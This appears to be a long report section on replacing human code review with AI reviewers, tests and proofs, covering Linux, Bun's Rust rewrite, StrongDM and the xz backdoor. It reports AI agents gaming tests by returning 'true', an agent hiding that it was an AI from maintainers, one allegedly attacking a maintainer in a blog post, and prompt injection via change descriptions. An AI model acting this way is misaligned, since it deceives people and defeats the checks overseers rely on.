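|---|---|---|
| One AI reviewer | 40% | 40% |
| Two AI reviewers | 16% | about 31% |
| Three AI reviewers | about 6% | about 30% |
| Two AI reviewers and the person | about 11% | about 22% |

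If AI reviewers miss defects independently of one another, adding a third helps more than adding a human reviewer. But if they tend to miss the same defects, a third adds almost nothing, while a human who misses most defects still catches nearly a third of those that remain. A team that removes its human reviewers because they perform worse than the AI on average could therefore let more defects through.

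People and AI probably miss some of the same bugs too, since difficult code is difficult for both. But the overlap is far from complete, because Sashiko found 53% of a set of bugs that people had missed.

Different models may also overlap less than the example assumes. *Three AI Models Scanned the Same Code. Their Bug Lists Barely Overlapped* (Smith, 2026) describes three models that reported mostly different bugs. Such low overlap favours using several models, but it also suggests that many bugs remain. Suppose that two models each find 20 real bugs and only two are the same. The second model has found a tenth of the first one's bugs. If it also found a tenth of all the bugs, the code contains about 200, of which the two models have found 38. Shared blind spots would make the true total higher still, because neither list can include a bug that neither model can detect.

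### AI reviews of AI-written changes

Researchers have counted AI reviews of AI-written changes but have barely begun to measure how good those reviews are. In the largest count, *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026) found that 248,641 of about 2.8 million changes by identifiable AI agents on GitHub, or 8.8%, had at least one review by an AI. The same product wrote and reviewed the change in 208,145 cases, and a different product reviewed it in 45,269, with some changes receiving both kinds of review. Such reviews were almost nonexistent in early 2025, but by that summer tens of thousands of changes a quarter received them.

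The study gives little sign that AI products review their own work leniently. Three of four products wrote 58–65% more comments per change, on average, when they reviewed their own changes. However, a minority of changes with very many comments accounted for most of the gap, and the changes may have differed. More comments also don't mean more defects found, and Selvanayagam and Ghaleb had no record of which changes were defective. They also couldn't tell which language model each product used, so two products might have run on the same model.

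We have better evidence about the mistakes an AI reviewer would need to catch. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two leading models to repair six serious security weaknesses in real software, under many different instructions. They counted a repair as successful only if it blocked every known way to exploit the weakness and didn't wrongly change how the program behaved. Few repairs met this standard. The models often blocked some ways to exploit the weakness but not others, or added a fragile check that satisfied the tests without removing the cause.

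A patch like that is hard to review because every line in it may be correct and the defect is a missing line. An AI reviewer would have to find every route to the weakness itself, and the model that wrote the patch failed at that step. Six difficult weaknesses aren't typical of everyday changes, but they are fairly typical of the changes to critical infrastructure software where mistakes matter most. The models were also capable ones from mid-2026, so the result isn't just due to older, weaker systems.

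### What would show that an AI reviewer matches a maintainer

An AI reviewer matches a maintainer on a piece of code if the changes it approves contain no more serious defects than the changes the maintainer would approve. To test this, researchers would have to give both of them the same changes and know the defects in advance.

The Linux kernel's mailing lists could supply much of the material for a test comparing AI and human reviewers. Researchers could collect patches in which a maintainer caught a bug before the merge, take the uncorrected versions, and mix them with patches whose bugs surfaced only later. Scores on the two groups would show which defects each kind of reviewer misses, including those that would get through if people stopped reading patches. The patches should date from after the AI model's training, or researchers should plant new defects, so that remembered answers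 don't inflate the AI reviewer's score.

Selvanayagam and Ghaleb propose planting known defects in realistic changes and comparing reviewers that use the same model that wrote the change, a related model or an independent one. For critical code, the comparison should also include a human maintainer of that code who has the usual tools and enough time. The test should include sound patches too, since a reviewer that rejects everything would catch every defect.

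Results should be reported separately for each subsystem, with each defect weighted by the harm it would do. Design needs its own score, because kernel reviewers comment on design more often than on bugs, and a later "Fixes:" line would rarely record a poor design. Several maintainers could judge the designs without knowing whether each objection came from a person or an AI.

A trial on live patches could follow without changing who merges them. The AI reviewer would record a decision to approve or reject each patch, and the maintainer would review the patch without seeing that decision. The pipeline would have merged any serious defect that the maintainer found in a patch the AI had approved. Defects found later would show what both had missed. Hiding the AI's decision matters because a maintainer who has seen an approval may read less carefully, which would make the AI reviewer look better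 than it is.

A good result would apply only to the model, prompts and code that the trial used. A newer model may find more defects overall but miss some that the old one caught, and Tabba's guides show that a correct prompt can become wrong when the code changes. A project that relied on an AI reviewer would have to keep a private set of test patches, add to it as new kinds of defect appeared, and rerun it before every update.

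## Tests and proofs that could stand in for a reader

A test runs the changed program and checks what it does, so a confident but mistaken commit message can't affect the result as it might sway an AI reviewer's opinion. A pipeline with good enough tests might therefore not need a reader, but most teams built their tests to work alongside readers. A typical test covers a case somebody predicted or a fault somebody has already met, and the team relies on reviewers to think of the rest. If nobody reads the code, the tests must also detect wrong behavior that no one predicted.

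### Where the expected result comes from

Every test needs a test oracle, which is a way to determine the right result. For a ten-pound bank transfer, the oracle is a sum that an engineer can do by hand. This is impossible for some programs. A grid operator, for example, may need to calculate how electricity would flow through 5,000 power lines if one failed. A computer can generate a million such cases, but nobody can work out the right answer to each, and a second program that checks the first could also be wrong. Researchers call this the test oracle problem.

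AI agents can write tests as quickly as they write code, but an agent's tests of its own code are weak evidence, because they may show only that the code matches the agent's reading of the request. Suppose a bank wants a £5 fee on transfers over £1,000, and the agent takes this to mean £1,000 or more. It writes code that charges the fee on a transfer of exactly £1,000, then writes a test that expects that fee. The test passes, and the bank overcharges customers who transfer exactly £1,000.

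Having another model write the tests helps if that model interprets the request differently. In *To Copilot and Beyond*, Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) used models from three companies to analyse a survey of 860 Microsoft developers, because models from one family can share errors. Using models from different companies makes sense for tests too, although these models also make some of the same mistakes.

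An agent may also write a test that checks nothing. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes an automatic safeguard against this. FrontierCode is a set of programming tasks for comparing AI models, built at Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. When an agent repairs a fault and adds a test for it, FrontierCode runs the new test on the old code, where it should fail because the fault is still there. Any pipeline could easily apply this check to bug fixes. It would catch a test that always passes, but not the bank's mistaken fee test, which fails on the old code and passes on the new.

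An oracle is stronger when it comes from a source other than the change's author, such as the previous version of the program, a published standard or a person who knows the bank's rules. The pipeline must also stop the agent from editing that oracle. Meta tries to do this by barring runbooks with "test" in their names.

### What each kind of test detects

A team would usually start with regression tests, which rerun old examples after every change and compare the results with the recorded answers. Developers often add one when they fix a bug. These tests are good at detecting when a known bug returns.

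Coverage tools record which lines of a program run during its tests, which helps to find cases that the regression tests leave out. If no test runs a line, the suite can't detect a mistake in it. But a test can run a line without checking its result, so coverage doesn't show that the suite would detect a mistake there. A suite with no checks at all could still reach 100% coverage.

Mutation testing measures whether the tests would detect a mistake. A tool makes copies of the program, plants one small fault in each and runs the tests on every copy. Suppose a bank's program approves a transfer if the amount is no more than the account's balance and no more than the customer's daily limit. The suite has two tests, both with a balance of £100 and a limit of £500. One checks that the program approves a transfer of £50, and the other checks that it refuses one of £150. Together they run every line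 and produce both possible decisions, so line and decision coverage are both 100%. The tool then plants six faults.

| Planted fault | Do the two tests detect it? |
|---|---|
| "No more than the balance" becomes "less than the balance" | No |
| "No more than the balance" becomes "at least the balance" | Yes |
| "And" becomes "or" | Yes |
| "No more than the limit" becomes "less than the limit" | No |
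| "No more than the limit" becomes "at least the limit" | Yes |
| The limit check disappears | No |

The tests detect three of the six faults, a score of 50%. Both tests would still pass if an agent deleted the daily limit. Three more tests raise the score to 100%: a transfer of exactly £100 from the £100 account, and transfers of £500 and £600 from an account holding £1,000.

Even a perfect mutation score shows only that the tests catch changes to existing code. If the programmer forgot to make the program also refuse transfers from frozen accounts, the tool has no line to alter. The failed security patches that Mierczuk and colleagues collected often had this kind of defect. Mutation testing is also slow. A suite that takes a minute would need about a week of computer time to check 10,000 planted faults, so a pipeline would normally plant them only in the lines that a change touches. Some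 planted faults don't change the program's behavior, and someone has to identify and discount them.

Property-based testing can find faults that nobody predicted. An engineer states a rule that should hold for every input, and a tool generates thousands of inputs in search of one that breaks it. For the bank, one rule might be that a transfer never changes the total amount of money in all accounts. Suppose the program reads both balances, subtracts the amount from one, adds it to the other and saves them both. If a customer with £100 transfers £30 to the same account, the program saves £70 and then £130, which raises the total by £30. An engineer might never think of testing a transfer from an account to itself, but a tool that picks both accounts at random from a short list will soon try one. The method misses faults that don't break the rule, such as sending every payment to the wrong customer,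 which leaves the total unchanged.

Fuzzing needs even less human input. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of odd or malformed inputs, keeps those that reach new parts of the code and varies them further. It usually detects a failure when the program crashes or a tool that watches for misuse of memory raises an alarm. Fuzzing is therefore very good at finding inputs that would stop a service or let an attacker in, but it can't detect a wrong number that the program returns without triggering either.

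A team can detect wrong numbers by running the old and new versions on the same inputs and comparing the results. Suppose an engineer fixes a bug that rejects names with an apostrophe. The engineer then replays a million past transfers through both versions, and 312 results differ. If all 312 customers have an apostrophe in their names, the change matches its description, at least for those transfers. If three of them don't, the change also did something nobody asked for, and the pipeline can hold it back without knowing which version gave the right answer.

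Replaying recorded inputs through the old and new versions of a program and comparing the results works best when a change shouldn't alter behavior, as when code is restructured. The comparison can't reveal a fault that both versions share, or one that depends on an input missing from the recording, such as a payment on 29 February. The replay also needs stand-ins for outside services, or it would send the recorded payments again.

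Other faults depend on timing rather than input. A simulation test can look for these by controlling the program's clock, network and disks, which lets it delay or lose a message, or crash a machine halfway through a write. This could expose the change that shortens a bank's wait for a reply from 30 seconds to 5 and makes customers pay twice. The test would delay a reply by 8 seconds, and its oracle would be the rule that no customer pays twice for one request. If the simulation can repeat the exact sequence of events, engineers can study a fault that might appear once a year in service. But they will miss any kind of failure they didn't build into the simulation.

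Tests on real hardware cover the parts that a simulation replaces with guesses. Engineers test protective relays, the devices that order circuit breakers to open, by connecting a real relay to a computer that simulates the grid. The computer feeds the relay realistic currents and voltages, and the simulated grid responds when the relay orders a breaker to open. A test at normal peak load would detect a missing zero in the relay's current limit, and a test with a short circuit would detect an extra zero. The equipment is expensive and runs in real time, so a team can't try a million cases a night on it.

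### How critical software fares today

The Linux kernel has extensive automated testing, but no single suite that every change must pass before a maintainer merges it. Intel runs a service that builds proposed patches in many configurations and reports failures to their authors. KernelCI, a project that several companies support, boots new kernels on real machines in multiple labs. Individual subsystems have their own tests, which vary widely in quality.

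Google's fuzzer syzkaller runs against the kernel continuously and has found thousands of bugs. It generates sequences of system calls, the requests that ordinary programs make to the kernel. Checks that developers add to the kernel then report errors such as the use of memory after the kernel has released it. These checks can also detect some cases where two processors access the same data without proper coordination, so syzkaller might find the effects of a wrong memory barrier, but only if the timing that exposes the error occurs during the test. Syzkaller would normally not detect that a file system had saved the wrong date for a file.

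Device drivers, the code that controls particular pieces of equipment, are a larger gap in testing, and they make up more than half of the kernel's source. A developer who tidies the driver for an industrial network card may not own the card, and kernel developers often label such patches "compile tested only". Developers can test some drivers against software imitations of the devices, but many rare devices have none. For the drivers of those devices, a maintainer who reads the patch may be the only check on its behavior before it reaches a factory.

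The blackout of August 2003 shows that ordinary testing can miss a fault in industrial control software. Alarm software in the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company, stopped working without warning. Operators didn't realise that power lines were failing, which contributed to a blackout that affected about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. General Electric, which supplied the software, found that two processes could write to the same data at once if they coincided within a few milliseconds. The company said that the software had run for more than three million hours without triggering this fault. Its engineers took weeks to reproduce it, which they did by adding delays to the code while feeding it alarms.

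A reader might well have missed that fault too. A timing simulation could have found it before release, since the engineers later found it with much the same method. For this type of latent defect, an operator would probably gain more from simulation than from a second reviewer.

### Whether maintainers would accept what the tests accept

Researchers have measured how often experts reject AI-written changes that pass good tests. They used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. An AI model receives a description of the problem and the code from before the repair. Hidden tests then check whether the model's patch solves the problem and leaves other features working. People wrote these tests for the original repairs, so the model can't fit them to its own reading of the problem.

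For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, had four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects review 296 AI-written patches. It did not tell them whether a person or a model had written each patch. To allow for inconsistent judgment, the maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A raw rate of 34% would therefore become 50%.

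After this adjustment, maintainers accepted patches at a rate about 24 percentage points below the automatic test score, and they would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Some rejections concerned style or project conventions, which wouldn't interrupt a payment service. The rejections that matter most for a pipeline without a reader were of patches that passed every test but didn't solve the problem or broke other code.

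The study probably overstates the gap for a well-run team in late 2026. The newest model it tested dates from September 2025, each model had a single attempt with no feedback, and METR expects better instructions would solve many of the problems. The maintainers also had to review the code without running their own tests. They rejected about a third of the human-written code that their projects had already merged, so their decisions are an imperfect standard of quality.

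The tests in SWE-bench Verified have faults. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers examined 138 problems that one of the company's models had not solved consistently, and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that the description didn't mention. One required a function called "get_annotation", so a correct repair with a different name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked features that the description had left out. Every model that OpenAI examined could also reproduce details of some problems or repairs from memory.

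These flaws mostly make tests too strict. A pipeline with such tests would waste effort by sending good changes back, but the strictness wouldn't cause it to merge bad ones. METR had maintainers look at a small sample of patches that failed the tests and found a valid repair for only 1 of 27 problems. This is compatible with OpenAI's result, because OpenAI deliberately chose problems that its model found hard, and the 82 or so flawed ones it found are about 16% of the whole benchmark.

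Lenient tests pose the greater danger when nobody reads the code. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks in the SWE-bench Pro benchmark are broken and withdraws its earlier recommendation of the benchmark. Human engineers judged that the main flaw in 9.4% of the tasks was tests that checked too little, so an incomplete repair could pass. AI agents with human supervision put the figure at 4.1%. If AI tends to overlook gaps in tests, a team shouldn't rely on it alone to certify that its test suite is complete. Mandl and Mandl (2026), in *AI-driven Software Development*, cite earlier evidence of the same weakness from the EvalPlus project, which added stricter tests to a standard benchmark and found that models were less capable than their scores had suggested.

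FrontierCode is designed to capture more of a maintainer's judgment. More than 20 experienced open-source developers wrote its tasks, each spending over 40 hours per task. They combined tests, limits on which files a patch may change, and questions about code quality for an AI judge. They also tried to pass their own checks with deliberately wrong solutions, then closed the gaps they found. Cognition calls a requirement a blocker if a maintainer would refuse to merge a patch that failed it. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero, and other patches are scored by how many requirements they meet.

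Scores have risen quickly but remain far from 100%. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced a harder version in October, on which Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a score of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2. A patch that passes every blocker can still lose points for quality, so these scores are not the shares of patches that a maintainer would merge. Fable 5.2 must have passed the blockers at least 49.1% of the time and may have passed them considerably more often.

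Ordinary tests can miss failures like these. In one task from the June version, a model had to send every warning through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 did so for only the first line of each long warning and sent the remaining lines directly to the same destination. The output was identical, but if someone later changed where the function sent warnings, the remaining lines would still go to the old destination. The October version adds requirements for what Cognition calls thoroughness, such as fixing a bug everywhere it occurs when the request mentions only one place. A test for the reported bug would pass even if the same bug remained elsewhere.

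Cognition sells a coding agent, and outside confirmation of the benchmark is limited. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* labels an earlier version "Not enough info", while Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* labels that older benchmark "Flawed". Cognition's work also reveals mistakes by human reviewers. For 80% of the tasks in the new version, Cognition's solution differs from the one the project merged, and its checks often exposed unusual cases that the merged code handled badly. One automated check found a security vulnerability in the merged code, which Cognition reported to the project's maintainers.

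FrontierCode also gives an idea of how much work it takes to replace a reader with tests. Forty hours of expert work on one task is far more than most teams would spend reviewing one change. Such tests are worth writing only if they keep working for thousands of later changes, so they suit lasting rules, such as "no customer pays twice", better than judgments about a particular design.

### Scenarios instead of readers

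StrongDM, which makes software that controls access to companies' computer systems, has gone furthest in relying on tests. On 6 February 2026, its three-person AI team published rules under which people neither write nor read code. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* reports that the team's agents had earlier passed some tests by writing useless code that always returned "true".

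StrongDM responded with scenarios, step-by-step descriptions of how a customer would use the product. The team hides them from the agents that write the code, so an agent can't tailor its work to them. An AI judge estimates how often the software would give customers what they need, which StrongDM calls satisfaction. The team also built working replicas of six products that its software connects to, including Slack and the login service Okta, so that it could run thousands of scenarios an hour without disturbing the real services.

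Hidden scenarios fix a weakness in tests that an agent writes for itself, because a person sets the expected result and the agent can't see it. They also let engineers concentrate on what customers need, which the engineers may understand better than the code. But satisfaction is an average, and it can be high even when one of the failures is disastrous. Suppose the software handles 998 of 1,000 scenarios correctly and one of the two failures lets a dismissed employee keep access to a bank's servers. A score of 99.8% gives that failure the same weight as a misplaced button. For critical software, a team would have to require success in every scenario where a failure would be that serious and use the average only for the rest.

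A Stanford Law School article criticises the approach as circular, since the same class of technology writes the code and decides whether it works. The replicas can make this worse. If Okta sometimes completes a request but reports an error, and the replica never does, the software can pass every scenario and still fail on its first day in use. A team can reduce this risk by sending the same requests to the replica and the real service and comparing the answers. The article also warns that when such software fails, nobody may know why or be able to repair it. It reports how fast the team produced working demonstrations but gives no defect rate, which would help to settle the argument.

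Some people who build tools for AI agents are sceptical too. According to AAIF, a foundation for open-source agent software, the company HumanLayer thinks a "dark factory", where nobody looks at the code, won't work until agents have much better ways to verify software.

### A million lines and an old test suite

A rewrite of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, tested this approach on a large scale. In May 2026 Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, used about 50 automated Claude workflows to translate 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig into another, Rust. The work took 11 days and produced a change of more than a million lines. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) writes that confidence in the change came mainly from an existing test suite with a million assertions, each of which checks one result, and from AI reviewers that looked for reasons the code was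 wrong. Sumner also monitored the workflows and corrected the instructions when the workflows made mistakes. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so it had an interest in the project's success.

The translation was supposed to preserve Bun's behavior, so the old version could serve as the standard for correct behavior. The tests were written in TypeScript, a different language from either version, so they could run unchanged on both. Few changes to critical software start with such a complete definition of the right result.

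The Russian news site LINUX.ORG.RU reports in *Bun завершил перенос с Zig на Rust* (2026) that Bun's whole test suite passed on six platforms before the merge, and that the team didn't remove or skip any tests. Yet people later found 19 regressions (cases where something that had worked stopped working) that the suite's million assertions had missed. The team says it has fixed them. The count includes only the regressions that somebody found. If it were complete, 19 in a million lines would be an excellent result.

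Bun's team ran a fuzzer around the clock and checked every commit for memory errors, but still had to fix a long list of them in the last Zig version. Many occurred only when operations happened in a particular order, such as resetting a compression stream while a write was in progress. Sumner moved Bun to Rust because Rust's compiler rejects many such errors before the program can run.

The translated code then needed further checks where the compiler's guarantees didn't apply. In one case, code that compiled without errors passed a block of memory to a C library and freed it too early, and the library would later have freed it again. An AI reviewer that was given only the change caught the mistake. About 4% of the Rust code, some 27,000 lines, is in sections marked "unsafe", where programmers must do some of the compiler's safety checks themselves.

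By July the Rust version was running inside Claude Code on millions of devices, by Willison's estimate. The first stable release came on 20 August, more than six weeks after the date Sumner first announced. Piirainen, a long-standing user, lists the missed dates in a critical account, *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, and counts over 5,000 open changes, many of them by AI. Translating the code quickly evidently didn't remove the work needed after the merge to produce a dependable release.

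Users also had to adapt to the new release. エンジニアノート's *【JS・フロントエンド】Bun 1.3→1.4 移行ログ* (2026), a post on a Japanese engineering blog, describes four things that broke in the move. Three of them mostly caused visible errors. The fourth was harder to notice, because a command that used to return all the waiting data now returned one piece at a time, so a program could process part of a file and stop. The post treats these as deliberate changes of the kind listed in the release notes, and the release contained much besides the translation, so they aren't evidence of mistakes by the AI. But they show why a program's own test suite can't protect everyone who depends on it. Bun's suite tests for the behavior its developers consider correct, and a user's program may rely on other behavior.

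The team has since strengthened its testing by using the large test suite of Node.js, an older program that Bun is meant to replace. Jarred, Ciro and colleagues (2026) report in *Bun 1.4* that the new release passes 1,517 more of Node's tests than the previous one. It passes 403 of the 415 tests for web connections, 193 more than before. These tests are better evidence than any that Bun's agents could have written, because the people who wrote them had no part in the translation.

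### What a formal proof covers

Tests try some inputs, but a formal proof can cover all of them. Engineers write a specification, a mathematical statement of what the program must do, and prove that the program always does it. A fairly small program called a proof checker confirms every step. Rust's compiler does something similar for a narrow set of memory errors, whereas a full proof can cover the program's entire behavior.

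The best-known example is seL4, a minimal operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines of C. In 2009 a team in Australia proved that the C code behaves as a separate specification describes. If the proof's assumptions hold, no input can make the kernel crash or use an invalid memory address. Testing and early use had already found 16 defects in the code, and the proof found another 144. No published comparison is stronger evidence that proof can find defects that tests and readers miss.

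The original proof of the seL4 kernel depended on the hardware, the compiler, the start-up code and a few hundred lines of assembly language being correct. Later work removed the need to trust the compiler on some processors. The proof applies only to particular processors and settings, and a device that writes directly to memory can undermine it unless the device's access is restricted. The proof also covers only the kernel, so a payment program running on seL4 can still be faulty, although the kernel can stop it from damaging other programs.

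The main obstacle was the amount of work. The proof took about 20 person-years, including work on new tools, compared with about two to design and write the kernel. Linux has some 40 million lines, more than 4,000 times as many as that kernel, and changes constantly. A change to proved code can invalidate part of the proof, and the guarantee doesn't hold again until somebody repairs it.

Linux already uses automatic proof to decide whether to run BPF programs supplied by users. Before the kernel runs one, its verifier follows the paths the program could take and tracks the values each variable could hold. It accepts the program only if it can prove that the program will finish and stay within the memory it may use. Nobody has to read the program or write a proof. But the verifier doesn't check whether the program does what it was meant to do, so it will accept a network filter that discards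 every payment message. It also rejects some harmless programs because it can't prove they are safe. Attackers have also found errors in the verifier's own code that let them take over the kernel.

By late 2026, AI had greatly reduced the labour of writing proofs. Anthropic reports that its newest model took 30 hours to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which means turning the published argument into a form that a proof checker can confirm. A human-led project to formalise the theorem had begun in 2024 with five years of funding. An operating system has more awkward details than a theorem, but proving things about either involves similar work, filling in thousands of small logical steps.

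Proofs also avoid the main weakness of AI review, which is that the team has to trust the reviewer's judgment. A proof checker rejects any step that doesn't follow, so the team can use a proof written by a model that is often wrong. If agents could repair proofs as fast as they change code, a pipeline could merge a faster version of a proved routine without anyone reading it, as long as the specification stayed the same. That would be a much firmer basis for automatic merging than any test score. The team would still need to measure speed and other properties that the specification leaves out.

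### Who judges the specification

A proof shows that code meets its specification, so someone still has to check that the specification is right. The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem is easy to check because it fits on one line, but the specification of seL4 runs to nearly 5,000 lines, more than half the length of the code it describes. Most of Linux has no formal specification. AI can draft one from the existing code, but the draft may include the code's faults as requirements, and a proof would then not catch them.

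The bank's transfers show how hard it is to say what a program should do. Suppose the specification requires only that a transfer leave the total money unchanged. A program that never moves money satisfies it, much as StrongDM's agents satisfied their tests by returning "true". The bank could add that the stated amount must leave the sender's account and reach the recipient's. But the program might still pay twice when a customer's phone loses its connection and sends the request again, so the bank would also have to require that the program carry out each request only once.

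The bank must then define what counts as the same request. Two payments of £3 to one café within a minute may be one payment that the phone sent twice, or separate payments for two coffees. If the specification treats them as one, the café loses money whenever a customer did buy two coffees, and if it treats them as two, some customers pay twice for one. A program can be proved to satisfy either specification for every possible input.

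A team can find some of these gaps with mutation testing, by planting a fault in the program and trying to repair the proof. If the proof still succeeds, the specification permits the faulty behavior, and somebody has to decide whether it should. For the two coffees, that decision requires knowing how customers and cafés use the service. Someone other than the specification's author should make it, for the same reason that teams ask a second person to read code.

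## Hostile changes, and the rules that require a second person

Teams build tests, AI reviewers and risk scores to catch mistakes, but an attacker can study why a pipeline rejected a change, revise it and submit it again. A pipeline that lets very few accidental faults through may therefore still be easy to get past on purpose. The traditional defence is to require a second person to approve each change. Some rules for critical software require this, while others require only a record of who authorised the change.

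### Why a low error rate doesn't stop an attacker

Suppose a pipeline wrongly accepts 2% of harmful changes. If a company's engineers and AI agents accidentally write 100 harmful changes in a year, the pipeline merges about two of them. An attacker who submits 100 hostile changes also gets about two through on average, but needs only one. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. Real attempts aren't independent. The chance is higher if the attacker learns from each rejection, and lower if a check rejects every version of an idea for the same reason.

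Attackers can often find out what a pipeline checks, because open-source projects publish their tests and sometimes the prompts for their AI reviewers. A risk score gives little protection against attackers, because it is based on past incidents, almost all of which were honest mistakes. An attacker can also mislead an AI reviewer through the description of a change, which a language model may even follow as instructions. A proof checker is much harder to fool, but an attacker can still exploit whatever the specification leaves out.

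Attackers can fool people too, but a maintainer who has rejected three odd patches from the same stranger will look harder at the fourth and may warn colleagues. A pipeline that checks each change separately doesn't take earlier attempts into account unless its team adds safeguards, such as limiting how often an account can try again and sending repeated near misses to a person. Meta avoids much of this problem because only its employees and approved programs can submit changes to RADAR, though an attacker could still steal an employee's account.

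### The xz backdoor

In 2024 an attacker nearly gained secret access to many Linux servers through xz, a widely used data compression library. Lasse Collin maintained it as an unpaid hobby. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) traces the attack to October 2021, when an account named "Jia Tan" began sending small, useful patches. In 2022 other accounts, most likely fakes, complained about slow progress and pressed Collin to hand over control. By the end of that year Jia Tan could merge changes directly. In February 2024 the account merged hidden code and published a release with a backdoor, which let the attacker run commands on certain machines without logging in.

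Nobody had to approve that merge, so the case partly supports requiring a second person. But a second person did handle an earlier change that prepared the way for the backdoor. An account named "Hans Jansen" sent it in June 2023, and Collin reworked it before Jia Tan merged it. The change looked like an attempt to make the program faster, and on its own it could have been only that.

A careful reader of the later changes would probably have missed the attack too. The hostile code was in test files that nobody could read as ordinary code, and the script that activated it was in the published package but not in the shared code. In early March, an automatic memory checker began reporting errors in the new version. Jia Tan committed a supposed fix, described in the timeline as an effective misdirection.

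Freund, who was not a security researcher, found the backdoor by tracing slow logins, not by reviewing xz. *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024) reports that over several weeks, Freund noticed that logins on test versions of Debian used too much processor time and that the memory checker reported errors. A refused login took 0.8 seconds with the backdoor installed, instead of 0.3. Freund traced the delay to xz and published a warning on 29 March, five weeks after the first compromised release. By then, few Linux distributions had adopted the compromised software, and most of those had it only in pre-release versions. The Intercept (2024) credits this chance discovery with averting a large-scale security catastrophe.

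Supporters of automation can point out that code review failed and that a measurement of the running program exposed the attack. An automatic test could easily flag a login that takes 2.7 times as long as before. Building the release directly from the shared code would also have left out the script that activated the attack, and the distribution Arch Linux switched to this method on 28 March. But the memory checker had already given correct warnings, and they did not help expose the attack until somebody kept asking what caused them. A pipeline that accepts any change that stops the warnings would have accepted Jia Tan's fix.

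### The Minnesota patches

Kernel maintainers did better in an experiment that they didn't know about. In August 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota used false identities to send them deliberately faulty patches. According to an LWN.net count quoted in Slashdot's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith*, the researchers sent five patches. One was an ordinary bug fix sent from the wrong account, and another was valid because the researchers made a mistake when trying to plant a bug. Maintainers accepted none of the three patches that contained real bugs, though the bug was not always the reason.

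Three patches are too few to measure how well maintainers detect sabotage. Maintainers who let through half of all such patches would still reject three in a row one time in eight. The count is also disputed. A kernel reviewer, error27 (2021), argues in *Looking back at the UMN episode* that a bug the researchers accused the reviewer of missing was not a bug.

TechRadar's *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches* quotes a report by the Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board, which concluded that developers had "caught, or ignored" every invalid patch. Either response keeps a patch out, but only catching it is evidence that review detects hostile code. Slow and overloaded maintainers give a project some accidental protection, because they may never answer a stranger's patch. An automated pipeline that considers every submission removes that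 protection.

The dispute became public in April 2021, when another developer at the university posted a buggy patch produced with an experimental analysis tool. The developer had acted in good faith, but maintainers mistook the patch for a new round of the experiment. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, posted 190 patches to undo the university's earlier work, and developers then had to check which of the original patches were sound. Most were, but by LWN.net's count, 42 were still due for removal after about a week of checking. A commenter on LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021) notes that the board's report thanked 85 developers for the re-review. The University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) added an email address that the board had missed, from which a visiting student had sent four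 patches.

When maintainers stop trusting a contributor, they have to re-examine everything that contributor sent. The Linux kernel's maintainers could do this for a few hundred patches from one university. If a company learned that an attacker had tampered with a coding agent or an AI reviewer, it might have to re-examine hundreds of thousands of merged changes. To know where to start, it would need a record of which model wrote each change and which model approved it.

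### An AI agent with a good reputation

Jia Tan took over a year to earn the right to merge changes. AI agents can build a public record much faster. Apostol's *AI Agent Targets OSS Maintainers with Autonomous Pull Requests, Bypassing Human Detection* describes an agent called "Kai Gritun", whose GitHub account dates from 1 February 2026. Within two weeks it had opened 103 pull requests in 95 projects. Maintainers merged several of them into well-known projects, including Nx, a tool for building software, without knowing that the contributor was an AI. The agent discussed its code with them and revised it. It then emailed other maintainers to offer paid services, citing the merged changes as credentials, and admitted to being an AI only when it wrote to an engineer at the security company Socket.

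The code was harmless. Socket acknowledged that open-source software had improved as a result, according to a CSO Online article reposted on longform.social. The maintainers judged the changes correctly, but they didn't know who had sent them and couldn't have found out from the code.

Kai Gritun's success suggests that pipelines are vulnerable when they decide partly on an author's record. In a project open to strangers, an agent could make enough useful changes within a few days to pass a threshold like RADAR's ten changes a year, then send a harmful one. To guard against this, the record would have to include something hard to fake, such as employment, a meeting in person or years of answering for earlier work.

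Agents may also pressure maintainers, as the fake accounts did with Collin. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) reports that an agent allegedly published a disparaging blog post about Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the plotting library Matplotlib, after he rejected its submission because the project wasn't accepting contributions from AI. An automated pipeline has an advantage over a tired volunteer here, because insults can't wear it down.

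### What a second person protects against

Under a two-person rule, nobody can merge a change until two authorised people, usually the author and a reviewer, have agreed to it. The rule protects against a dishonest or coerced employee and against a thief with one stolen password. Suppose 200 engineers can merge code, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing control of their account in a given year. Without the rule, an attacker needs only one account, and the chance that at least one is stolen that year is about 18%. With the rule, the attacker needs two, and the chance falls to just under 2% if the thefts are independent. The real benefit is smaller, because an attacker who has one account will go after another.

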